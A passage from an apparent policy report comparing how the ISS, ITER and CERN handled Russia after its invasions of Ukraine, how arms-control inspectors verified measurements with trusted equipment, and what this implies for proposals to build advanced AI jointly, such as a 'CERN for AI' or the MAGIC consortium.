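On the day of the 2022 invasion, President Biden said new sanctions would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if they blocked cooperation. The threat was credible because Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the station in orbit.

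In the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia and its Western partners broke off several space projects. Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to American companies, withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana and refused to launch satellites for the British company OneWeb. The European Space Agency suspended work with Russia on ExoMars, a Mars rover due to launch on a Russian rocket that September. Work on the International Space Station continued as usual, and at the end of March a Soyuz brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei and two cosmonauts back to Earth on schedule.

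On 15 July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft, and on the same day President Putin dismissed Rogozin. Eleven days later the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". Under the station's treaty a state can leave only after giving a year's written notice, which Russia never gave. In 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. Russia's public announcements were a poor guide to its plans in both crises, probably because its cosmonauts had no other station to fly to.

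Under the seat exchange, each country carries one of the other's crew members on its flights, and neither pays the other. At least one American and one Russian must always be aboard to run their countries' connected halves of the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). In an emergency, astronauts normally go home in the craft they came in. If Americans flew only on Dragon, the SpaceX capsule NASA has used since 2020, and Russians only on Soyuz, the loss of one capsule could leave half the station without anyone trained to operate it.

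The exchange proved useful to both countries in the winter of 2025-26. On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz took off from Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan that Russia rents, with two cosmonauts and the American Chris Williams. They reached the station safely, but a service platform under the rocket collapsed and damaged the only pad Russia could use for flights to the station. Russia could send neither crews nor cargo until it repaired the pad. In January 2026 NASA brought a Dragon crew of four home about a month early because one of them had a medical problem, which left only Williams and the two cosmonauts on board. Without the exchange there would have been no American on the station until the next Dragon arrived in February. That Dragon also carried a cosmonaut, whom Russia might otherwise have been unable to send.

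By then the United States and Russia depended on each other less than in 2014. The United States had its own crew capsule, and American cargo ships could do some of the work of Russian ones. A few months without Russian launches was therefore an inconvenience, but in 2014 it would have stopped all crew changes.

Russia was launching crews from Baikonur again by July 2026. Jared Isaacman attended a launch, the first NASA administrator to do so since 2018. During his visit, Russia agreed to support the station through 2030 and to continue the seat exchange until then. The United States had adopted that date in 2021, Europe and Japan in 2022, and Canada in 2023. For several years, NASA had therefore planned to operate the station for two years longer than Russia had promised to help keep it in orbit. The two agencies also discussed the long-running air leaks in the Russian segment, which they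 disagree about.

Even NASA's plan for retiring the station at first relied on Russia. Russian cargo ships were to push the station down into the Pacific, but NASA came to doubt that they were powerful enough. In June 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a special craft for the job, for up to $843 million.

### Russian parts for ITER

In March 2022 Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists called for ITER to ban Russia. Science|Business reported that Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told members of the European Parliament that the treaty had no provision for excluding a signatory. He thought some kind of sanction was technically possible, but ITER's members would have to find a compromise, including China and India, which had not condemned the invasion. The EU could still reduce its own dealings with Russian companies on its share of the work.

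Expelling Russia would also have left the reactor short of parts. Russia was making eight of ITER's 24 gyrotrons, which heat the hot gas with powerful electromagnetic waves. It was also a major supplier of the superconducting material for the magnets and was responsible for one of the six large ring-shaped magnets around the vessel. An official of Russia's ITER agency called the country's contribution practically indispensable, according to TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the other members could probably have replaced the parts in time, but each replacement would have required a new factory order and caused further delay.

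EU sanctions slowed Russian deliveries to ITER but did not stop them. According to Panek, no sanctions applied to fusion technology in March 2022. The EU then tightened its rules many times. *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes* (Grigolli and Piacentini, 2023) describes how the sanctions added nuclear-sector restrictions to existing export controls. But several of the bans exempted civil nuclear work, including joint research, which left room for ITER.

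Transporting the Russian parts to ITER was harder. The Russian ring magnet was about nine metres across and had to travel by sea from St Petersburg. It was reportedly due to leave in May 2022, but the EU had closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships in April. The magnet left in November and reached the ITER site in February 2023. The EU had also banned Russian road hauliers, so smaller loads needed a different carrier or an exemption.

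Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reports that the EU's auditors suggested Russia's involvement would delay ITER and raise its costs, which ITER denied. Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, put the added cost of recent inflation at €144 million in 2008 prices, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament. But this figure includes inflation caused by the pandemic's supply problems as well as by the war, and it would have been much the same if Russia had left ITER, since the war raised prices everywhere.

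Some European politicians still want Russia out of ITER. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a written question to the European Commission, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russian membership deeply problematic but conceded that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Three members of the European Parliament asked the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, whether the EU would phase out its dependence on Russia's participation. He replied that ITER's rules let members leave but do not allow the others to expel them. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* called for strict enforcement of the sanctions, including limits on Russian components in Europe's deliveries to ITER.

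Objections to Russia's role in ITER are partly about technology. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that ITER has become an exception to the sanctions that serves Russia, because Russian institutes help develop critical components, some of the knowledge has military uses, and ITER's legal immunities as an international organisation make it harder to police. This concern is reasonable, although tokamak technology has fewer military uses than rocket technology.

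ITER's relations with Russia have grown closer. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow that could cover joint training for tokamak operators and research on the sudden loss of control of the hot gas. A month later the Russian science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site with a delegation of twenty, and ITER's *Member visit* (2026) quotes him calling the project "a unique space of trust". Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* reports that Andrea Wechsler, one of the three parliamentarians who had questioned Jørgensen, told Euronews that the Commission should reassess whether such agreements were consistent with its policy on Russia.

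Russia also has some power over other countries' participation in ITER. The United Kingdom took part through the EU's nuclear community and decided in 2023 not to rejoin that community. *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that a separate arrangement with ITER would need the agreement of the founding members, including Russia. The UK would therefore need Russia's agreement even though it was arming Ukraine.

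### CERN's break with Russia

CERN's Council suspended Russia's Observer status on 8 March 2022 and ruled out new collaborations with the country. Later that month it withdrew CERN scientists from committees at Russian institutions and barred Russian scientists from CERN's committees. In June it announced that it intended to end the cooperation agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus when they expired in 2024, though it could still reconsider. It confirmed the decision in a final vote on 15 December 2023, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

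CERN's agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically if the Council had not acted. CERN (2023) explained that such agreements normally run for five years and then renew unless one party gives written notice at least six months before the end. CERN announced the result as a decision of the whole Council, so the announcement doesn't show how many members had doubts. Russia had no vote at any stage, because Observers don't have one.

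About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reports that CERN said in September 2024 that ending cooperation with Russian institutes would affect some 500 people. The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* puts the number at about 350, which may leave out people who had already moved to other employers. About 90 had found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay.

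CERN had nearly three years to prepare, and its staff used the time to hand over tasks and help colleagues who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs for the experiments, and about 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades. These sums were small compared with CERN's annual income of about 1.2 billion francs. CERN's research director thought the teams had replaced the lost expertise in most cases, but not necessarily in all.

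The Council kept the agreement with JINR but barred new joint projects and let only the scientists already involved continue existing work. JINR, which had 16 member countries, describes itself as an international organisation. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, argued that this status was misleading. She pointed out that Russia supplied nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees. She added that JINR worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for trying to obtain goods for the military. Putin had also visited JINR in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security.

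CERN's members declared in 2022 that one country's aggression against another was contrary to CERN's values. Supporters of the break with Russia also noted that Russian scientific institutions had endorsed the war. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision to cut ties politicised and unacceptable. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, thought it betrayed CERN's tradition of bringing countries together. Gerson Sher, who had spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and later Russia, disagreed. He said that the war in Ukraine, unlike the Cold War, was "a hot war", and he expected relations to resume once it ended.

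Alexander Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and works at a German laboratory, worried that young Russian physicists might turn to China or to military work. Russia is trying to recruit those who return from CERN. According to RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026), the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that a programme to employ them would start in 2026, and that they could help with large projects in Russia, such as a new particle collider in Dubna. He also said that many had already returned, but gave no figures.

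### How a partner can leave

The founding documents of all three projects let a member resign, but they differ on whether the others can force one out.

| | ISS | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's standing in early 2022 | Partner | Full member | Observer, with a renewable five-year agreement |
| How a state leaves | With one year's written notice | After the treaty's first ten years, from the end of the financial year following its notice. The host may not leave. | A member leaves at the end of the financial year after its notice. A cooperation agreement lapses with six months' notice from either side. |
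| Can the others expel it? | No provision | No provision | Two-thirds of the members can remove one that fails in its obligations |

A member that leaves ITER still owes its full share of the construction cost, and one that leaves once the reactor is running must also help pay to dismantle it. This removes most of the financial reason to leave during construction.

Under the space station's treaty, partners need only try to agree on terms before a departure takes effect, but the rules for Canada are much stricter. Article 28, reproduced in *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998) on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency, describes the Canadian contribution as essential. If Canada leaves, it must quickly give the United States whatever is needed to operate the Canadian equipment, including drawings, software and spare parts, and the United States must pay compensation for the equipment it takes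 over. Russia has no similar duty, although the station needs Russian engines at least as much as Canada's robotic arm. Canada was an ally with a small share, and Russia would probably have refused such a clause.

A treaty for a jointly built AI would need something like the Canadian clause. The partners would have to agree in advance who keeps the weights when one of them leaves, who may continue training the system, and what documentation the departing partner must hand over.

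### Why the outcomes differed

Russia's place was generally more secure in the projects that needed it more. Physical dependence best explains why cooperation on the space station continued. Neither the United States nor Russia could easily run its half alone, and a failed attempt could have killed the crew or let the 400-tonne station fall where it could do damage. ITER would have survived without Russia but finished later. CERN could replace Russia's money and most of its work, and the accelerator kept running.

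ESA ended its ExoMars partnership with Russia within months of relations breaking down, even though the European rover needed a Russian rocket to launch it and a Russian platform to land it on Mars. ESA now hopes to launch the rover in 2028 with American help. It may have been able to leave because the rover was still on the ground, so stopping meant years of delay and extra expense but endangered nobody. Dependence seems to hold rivals together most firmly when the machine is already running and would be dangerous to abandon. ITER is not yet running, and its other members need Russia less with each Russian part that arrives. Yet ITER's ties with Russia had grown by 2026, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation.

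Russia's legal position better explains why it stayed in ITER. It was a full member, and the other members had no legal way to remove it. Its agreement with CERN had an expiry date, so CERN's members could end the relationship without breaking a promise. But the form of an agreement does not determine how governments use it. CERN signed a new five-year agreement with Russia after the annexation of Crimea, and it kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Russia after 2022. A permanent stake does not always protect the work either. Russia was a shareholder in the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany, and had paid about a quarter of its construction cost. In March 2022 the laser's managers suspended their agreements with Russian institutes, which ended most of the cooperation even though Russia kept its shares.

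Voting rules also mattered. CERN's Council consisted almost entirely of European governments that opposed the invasion, and it could act without Russia's consent. At ITER, China and India would have had to agree to any serious measure, and Russia could have vetoed anything that required unanimity. The rules for expelling a member may matter more than the rules for ordinary decisions. Russia was a full member of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but the statute allowed the other members to expel it, and they did so in March 2022.

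The ISS, ITER and CERN alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Russia was hardest to replace at the ISS and ITER, where it was also a full partner with a say in decisions. At CERN it was easier to replace, had only a temporary agreement and had no vote. Any one of these differences could explain why the outcomes differed, and so could others, such as CERN's European membership or the strong feelings of its Ukrainian scientists. The additional cases help a little, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways. Science|Business described European laboratories' ties with Russia in 2022 as ranging from business as usual to full expulsion, so governments and laboratory directors clearly had some choice.

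In both crises Russia was attacking a country outside the partnership, and it never fought the United States directly. A war over Taiwan could put American and Chinese forces in combat with each other, and none of the three projects has been through anything like that. The partners also had time. CERN took more than two and a half years to finish breaking with Russia, and Russia announced that it would leave the station but never gave the formal notice that would have started a one-year withdrawal period. If both sides consulted a joint AI system in a crisis, one of them might decide to withdraw from it in an afternoon.

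A joint AI system would start without the mutual dependence that did most to keep the space station partnership together, since either government could leave with a copy of the weights. The governments could create some dependence, for instance by splitting the computers that run the system between the two countries so that neither half works alone. But this would let each side shut the system down, and the station's history suggests that the side with more alternatives would soon be in the stronger position.

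## Whether building together made the machine trusted

NASA and Roscosmos kept the space station running through both crises, but in 2026 they still disagreed about whether a tunnel at its Russian end was safe. Working together only requires each agency to do its share, and they have found it much harder to accept each other's claims about the station when they cannot fully check them.

### Joint safety reviews

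Each partner in the International Space Station inspects its own part and certifies its structure as sound, and the others mostly take its word. A 2024 audit by NASA's inspector general, *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030*, reported that NASA officials were confident Roscosmos could certify the Russian segment up to 2030. Engineers from the two agencies also meet routinely to discuss problems.

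A Joint Commission reviews safety at a higher level. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* describes it as two advisory committees combined, one for each agency. It goes back to the Shuttle's flights to Mir, when Thomas Stafford, the American commander on Apollo-Soyuz, led one group and Vladimir Utkin, a Soviet missile designer, led the other. NASA's *Past Meetings and Reports* dates their first joint report to June 1996. The commission can only give advice. After a fire and a collision on Mir in 1997, NASA also took separate American advice before sending its next astronaut there.

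### The hole in the Soyuz

On the night of 29 August 2018, controllers noticed the station was slowly losing air. The next day the crew traced the leak to a hole about two millimetres wide in a docked Soyuz, and a cosmonaut sealed it with epoxy. Rogozin, who had recently become head of Roscosmos, said someone with an unsteady hand had drilled the hole. He did not rule out sabotage, on the ground or in orbit.

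The more ordinary explanation was that a factory worker had drilled through the wall by accident and plugged the hole with something that passed the tests and then gave way in orbit. But the Russian press soon carried a rumour that American astronauts had drilled it so that a sick colleague could go home early. That September the heads of the two agencies agreed to say no more about the cause until the Russian investigation finished. In December two cosmonauts went outside, cut through the insulation and took samples from around the hole. They had to do this in orbit because that section of a Soyuz burns up on the way home.

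In August 2021 the news agency TASS published claims by an anonymous Russian official that Serena Auñón-Chancellor, an American who had flown up in that Soyuz, might have drilled the hole. The official complained that a camera where the two segments meet had not been working, and that the Americans had refused lie-detector tests. NASA's leaders publicly defended her. NASA reportedly knew where its astronauts were when the leak began, and that none were near the Soyuz. Nobody has published evidence against her, and Roscosmos does not seem to have published its findings.

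Each agency held evidence the other would have needed. Russia had the samples and the factory records, and NASA knew where its crew had been. The flights continued despite the quarrel. Auñón-Chancellor herself had gone home in the patched Soyuz in December 2018, with a Russian commander.

### Nauka's thrusters

Russia's laboratory module Nauka docked with the station on 29 July 2021. About three hours later, its thrusters began to fire as they would to move it away from the station. Controllers countered by firing the engines on Zvezda, then those on a docked Progress, and regained control of the station after about 45 minutes. NASA first said that the station had turned by 45 degrees, but its flight director later put the figure at about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns.

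The controllers could not switch Nauka off immediately. It could take direct commands only from ground stations in Russia, and the station would not pass over one for more than an hour. The thrusters stopped before then, possibly because they had run out of fuel. Vladimir Solovyov, who directed flights for the Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that had wrongly commanded the module to withdraw.

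NASA said that the crew had never been in danger, although its flight director had declared an emergency. It relied largely on the Russian engineers who knew the software to explain the cause. NASA could measure the station's rotation itself, but the first figure it gave the public was far too low. A wrong account can therefore come from a country's own agency, even when no one intends to mislead.

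### The leak in Zvezda

The longest dispute concerns a short tunnel at the back of Zvezda, the module whose late delivery had cost NASA so much. The tunnel, which leads to a docking port for Progress cargo ships, began to leak in September 2019. At one point the station was losing 1.35 kilograms of air a day, five times the normal amount, as SpaceNews reported. Roscosmos at first suspected the American segment, according to Gazeta.ru. In the autumn of 2020 the crew found and patched a crack in the tunnel, but the station kept losing air at about twice the normal rate.

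In November 2021 NASA's Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA address the risks from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partly accepted the recommendation, and the following month the United States committed to operating the station through 2030.

The leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day in February 2024 and peaked at 3.7 pounds in April, according to iDNES.cz's *Rusko by mohlo nadobro uzavřít tunel v části svého segmentu na ISS*. By August, NASA rated the tunnel risk five out of five for both likelihood and impact. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch to the tunnel before the leak became too large, but NASA OIG found that the two agencies had not agreed on what "too large" meant. Closing the hatch permanently would have left the station with one fewer cargo port and made it use more fuel to hold its position and altitude.

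The Joint Commission met in Moscow that September but could not agree on what had caused the leaks or how dangerous they were. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who had succeeded Stafford as head of the American side, described the disagreement publicly. The Russians thought tiny vibrations had most probably worn out the metal, while NASA suspected several causes together, including pressure, stresses left in the metal and the properties of the material. The Russians thought it was safe to carry on, "but they can't prove that to our satisfaction", as SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* quotes him. He added that the Americans couldn't prove to the Russians that it was unsafe.

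The agencies disagreed about how likely a rare disaster was even though they had shared metal samples, welds and Russian investigation reports, so secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. That likelihood is hard to establish from a few cracks in a structure that nobody can bring back to a laboratory. In Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell calls a sudden, catastrophic widening of a crack unlikely but not impossible. Two competent engineers could accept that description and still disagree about whether to keep using the tunnel.

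Cabana's commission recommended bringing in outside experts from universities or industry. NASA did so and waited for Russia to do the same. In the meantime, it took a precaution that did not require agreement. Whenever the cosmonauts opened the tunnel, the crew closed the hatch between the Russian and American segments, with each side's crew members in their own segment. The American astronaut Mike Barratt called this "not a comfortable thing".

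Roscosmos announced in June 2025 that the leak had stopped, although its deputy head, Sergei Krikalev, said in July that some air was still escaping. In March 2026 a NASA official told Congress that there were no more leaks. By April the specialists had narrowed the cause to either metal fatigue from pump vibration or cracking caused by corrosion, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*, but they still disagreed about the danger.

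The leak was back to two pounds a day in the first week of June. NASA later explained that Roscosmos had decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack, in a way that could have put more stress on the surrounding structure. On the morning of 5 June, NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard into the Dragon capsule, ready to leave, while two cosmonauts stayed behind to do the work. About two hours later, Roscosmos called off the cutting to take more measurements instead, and the five came out.

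The two agencies described that morning differently. Roscosmos said the crew was not in danger and that "NASA astronauts" had moved to the Dragon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* points out that Roscosmos left out that one of the five was a Russian cosmonaut. NASA said it strongly supported the decision to pause, but it had apparently been less polite in private. According to Futurism, an anonymous NASA official told Ars Technica that the agency had threatened to put its astronauts in the capsule as a public protest, and that the Russians "didn't care". The official was giving one side's account and had an interest in it.

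Progress MS-36 launched to the station on 24 November 2026, when Zvezda's port was next in turn to receive a cargo ship. It docked instead at Rassvet, a module that usually takes crewed craft, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. This fits an earlier Ars Technica report, based on two anonymous NASA officials, that Russia had decided to stop its crews from entering the tunnel. Kommersant explains that ships could still dock at the far end to transfer fuel or raise the station's orbit. The space journalist Anatoly Zak, in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, describes the closure as permanent. The Insider reported a claim by the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin, made on his Telegram channel, that NASA had forced the closure on Roscosmos, but nobody has confirmed it.

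The head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, had denied on 29 October that the agency was closing anything. Krikalev said Roscosmos was holding the tunnel at 200 to 250 millimetres of mercury, which Kommersant also reported. That is about a third of normal air pressure, too low to unload a ship in ordinary clothes, although the port still works for its other purposes. So both accounts may be partly true. If so, the agencies have most of the precaution NASA wanted, without Russia having to admit that the tunnel was dangerous.

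### Two detectors at CERN

Physicists at CERN guard against mistakes by building a second instrument. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors on the Large Hadron Collider, look for the same particles, but separate teams designed them in different ways. ATLAS is about 46 metres long and has enormous ring-shaped magnets around its outside. CMS is half as long and about twice as heavy, with one very strong magnet near its centre. ATLAS measures the energy of light with liquid argon, while CMS uses crystals from Russia and China. A fault in one design should therefore not appear in the other.

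On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which physicists had been seeking since the 1960s to complete their account of how particles get mass. CMS measured the particle's mass at about 125.3 gigaelectronvolts and ATLAS at about 126.5. Physicists normally claim a discovery at "five sigma", a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. ATLAS had reached 5.0 and CMS 4.9. The CMS team had chosen not to look at the most important part of the new data until it had fixed its method of analysis, so that its hopes could not influence the result.

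A second instrument can also show that a surprising result is wrong. In 2011 a team at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos, sent from CERN, seemed to travel faster than light. The team later found a badly connected cable, and another detector in the same laboratory showed the neutrinos travelling no faster than light.

Two detectors can agree and both be wrong. In December 2015, CERN's ATLAS and CMS detectors both saw hints of a new particle near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but by August 2016 the hints had disappeared as more data came in. The two detectors also share an accelerator, much of their simulation software and their background theory, so an error in any of those could mislead both.

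CERN's method of comparing results from two separate detectors works for catching honest mistakes. Both teams recruited from many of the same countries, so governments weren't using the detectors to check each other, and nobody had much reason to rig one. Arms inspectors, by contrast, have had to assume that the other side might rig the equipment.

### Measuring a rival's bomb

For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked that no banned missiles left it. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, did the same at a plant in Utah. Rivals usually prefer to inspect each other themselves. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found that in those between two parties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties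 with many members used inspectors from an institution nearly half the time. Part of the reason for the difference is that two countries can arrange visits without setting up an organisation.

Inspectors often rely on instruments whose readings both sides have to believe. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Analysts usually estimated the size of a test from the waves it sent through the Earth, and the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of those waves than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. This difference was one source of American suspicion, because anyone who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada readings would overestimate their size.

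The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. This method required visits to the test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

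The teams ran the experiment together, but each brought its own equipment, so neither had to trust the other's readings. This is much harder to arrange when they are measuring a warhead instead of an explosion.

### Authentication and certification

The radiation from a warhead can reveal how it works. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without revealing its shape or exact composition. Their answer was an "information barrier". A detector takes the full measurement inside a shielded box, and a computer in the box compares it with agreed thresholds, which could include the type of plutonium and a minimum mass. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

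The inspector then has to trust the light. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment gives true results, for instance that the host can't turn the light green with a hidden switch. Certification is the host's check that the equipment leaks no secrets, for instance through a small radio transmitter. The two checks conflict. An inspector would like to see the raw measurements, but the host wants to hide them. And once the equipment has measured a secret object, the host won't let anyone take it away for examination, because it might still hold some of the data.

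Random selection avoids part of this problem. The host supplies several identical boxes, and before any box has measured a secret, the inspectors randomly choose one to use and others to take home and dismantle. Suppose the host has rigged two of ten boxes, and the inspectors dismantle three and always recognise a rigged box when they open it. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use a rigged box and dismantle three unrigged ones. The chance of that is 2/10 × 6/9, or about 13 percent. No other number of rigged boxes gives the host better odds, and with two, the inspectors would dismantle at least one rigged box more than half the time.

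The calculation holds only if inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. Choosing boxes at random doesn't help if every box contains the same well-hidden flaw. Computer chips are the hardest part to check. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the visible layout the same.

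In 2007, engineers from the United Kingdom and Norway began trying to design an information barrier together, in a project called the UK-Norway Initiative. The partnership was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain played the inspector, with a harmless radioactive source as the mock weapon. The engineers kept the equipment simple so that both sides could understand all of it.

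Designing the box together removed arguments about how it was supposed to work, but it did not prove that a particular box matched the design. Whoever bought the components, assembled them or stored the finished box until the inspection could have changed something. In a real inspection, the host would also control the building and insist on handling anything that came near its warheads. The two countries were allies with no reason to cheat each other, yet they still treated authentication as an unsolved problem.

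### The chip that both sides would trust

People who hope to verify agreements about AI sometimes say that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both would trust. This is roughly true of warhead measurements. There seems to be no public record of a processor that both governments approved for them, and no treaty between the two has used an information barrier. The Trilateral Initiative ended with most of its technical work done, but neither government submitted any material for inspection under it.

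The two countries did accept simpler electronics. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later under New START, inspectors used neutron detectors that the host had examined first. Russian and American laboratories also kept working on an information barrier after 2002, and the Russians demonstrated a prototype in the closed city of Sarov in 2009. The two governments never had to decide whether to rely on the barrier, because no treaty required one. So the record doesn't show that agreement on a chip was impossible.

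The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser have since suggested using very old chips. They built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1975 processor later used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. It also has only a few thousand transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, so an inspector can check them against the original design under a microscope.

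## Proposals to build AI jointly on these models

Gary Marcus, an American psychologist who writes about AI, suggested a "CERN for AI" at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre there. Since then, people have used the phrase for very different plans. Most would bring together friendly countries, and very few are designed for two rivals.

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, reportedly found 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", with four different meanings. It can mean a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial AI companies, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way for Europe to get enough computing power to compete, or a joint project to build the most advanced models. This summary comes second-hand from a reply posted under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which its author said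 had been "vibe written with Claude", an AI model. The summary does not include a count for each meaning.

### A shared laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions and names CERN and ITER as precedents for one of them, the AI Safety Project. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could look for ways to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a test that detects a dangerous ability before a company releases a model. It would not build advanced models itself.

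This is closer to what CERN does than most plans that use its name. But CERN owns its accelerator, while the AI Safety Project would depend on companies to let it study their models. Ho and colleagues doubt that it would get enough access, and wonder whether its researchers would do more good by staying at the companies. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, writes that a CERN-like body would need its own data centres, and staff to manage relations with companies and governments.

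### Europe's plans

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a much larger project. It would develop AI that people can trust and help Europe catch up in the technology. Its members, in several tiers, would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would be a joint undertaking, a type of body that the EU can set up under its existing treaties and already uses for its supercomputers. The Centre puts the cost at €30 to 35 billion over three years.

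The EU's own programme, InvestAI, is less like a single laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the partnership in February 2025. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that it would get €200 billion from the EU, industry and others, including €20 billion from the EU. Swissinfo describes the whole €200 billion as money for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, but this seems to confuse the total with the EU's contribution. Swissinfo also raises the possibility that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could be left out.

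Some European researchers object that the Commission has borrowed CERN's name without its structure. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* cites Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, on why CERN succeeded. Cairne's reasons include CERN's own treaty, decades of stable public funding, and freedom from control by industry, any one country or the Commission. InvestAI, launched by the Commission, relies partly on industry money and lacks most of these features. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue for a single research centre and warn against diluting or repackaging the idea.

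The EU's science advisers had earlier backed a more modest institute, spread over several sites, that would help scientists use AI. A Commission official told Science Business that the most likely course was a pilot within the EU's existing research programme, with expansion from 2028. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a central laboratory for RAISE, the Commission's later initiative on AI in science. The laboratory would have its own computers and research teams and would also coordinate work elsewhere in Europe.

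A European system would come from neither the United States nor China, but China would have little reason to consider it neutral because most of the countries building it would be American allies.

### A monopoly for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single organisation with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can. Member states would prohibit everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Companies that rent out computing power would enforce the limit by refusing larger jobs, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not comply.

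The proposed limit on a training run was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. The limit would therefore have banned a training run that used even a tenth as much computing as a model that was already on sale.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and make them more powerful only if it could show they were safe. It would keep its computers off the internet, and each scientist would see only part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a country like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They also want it to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, because a method for making small models more capable might make the largest ones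 dangerous. CERN's convention, by contrast, requires open publication.

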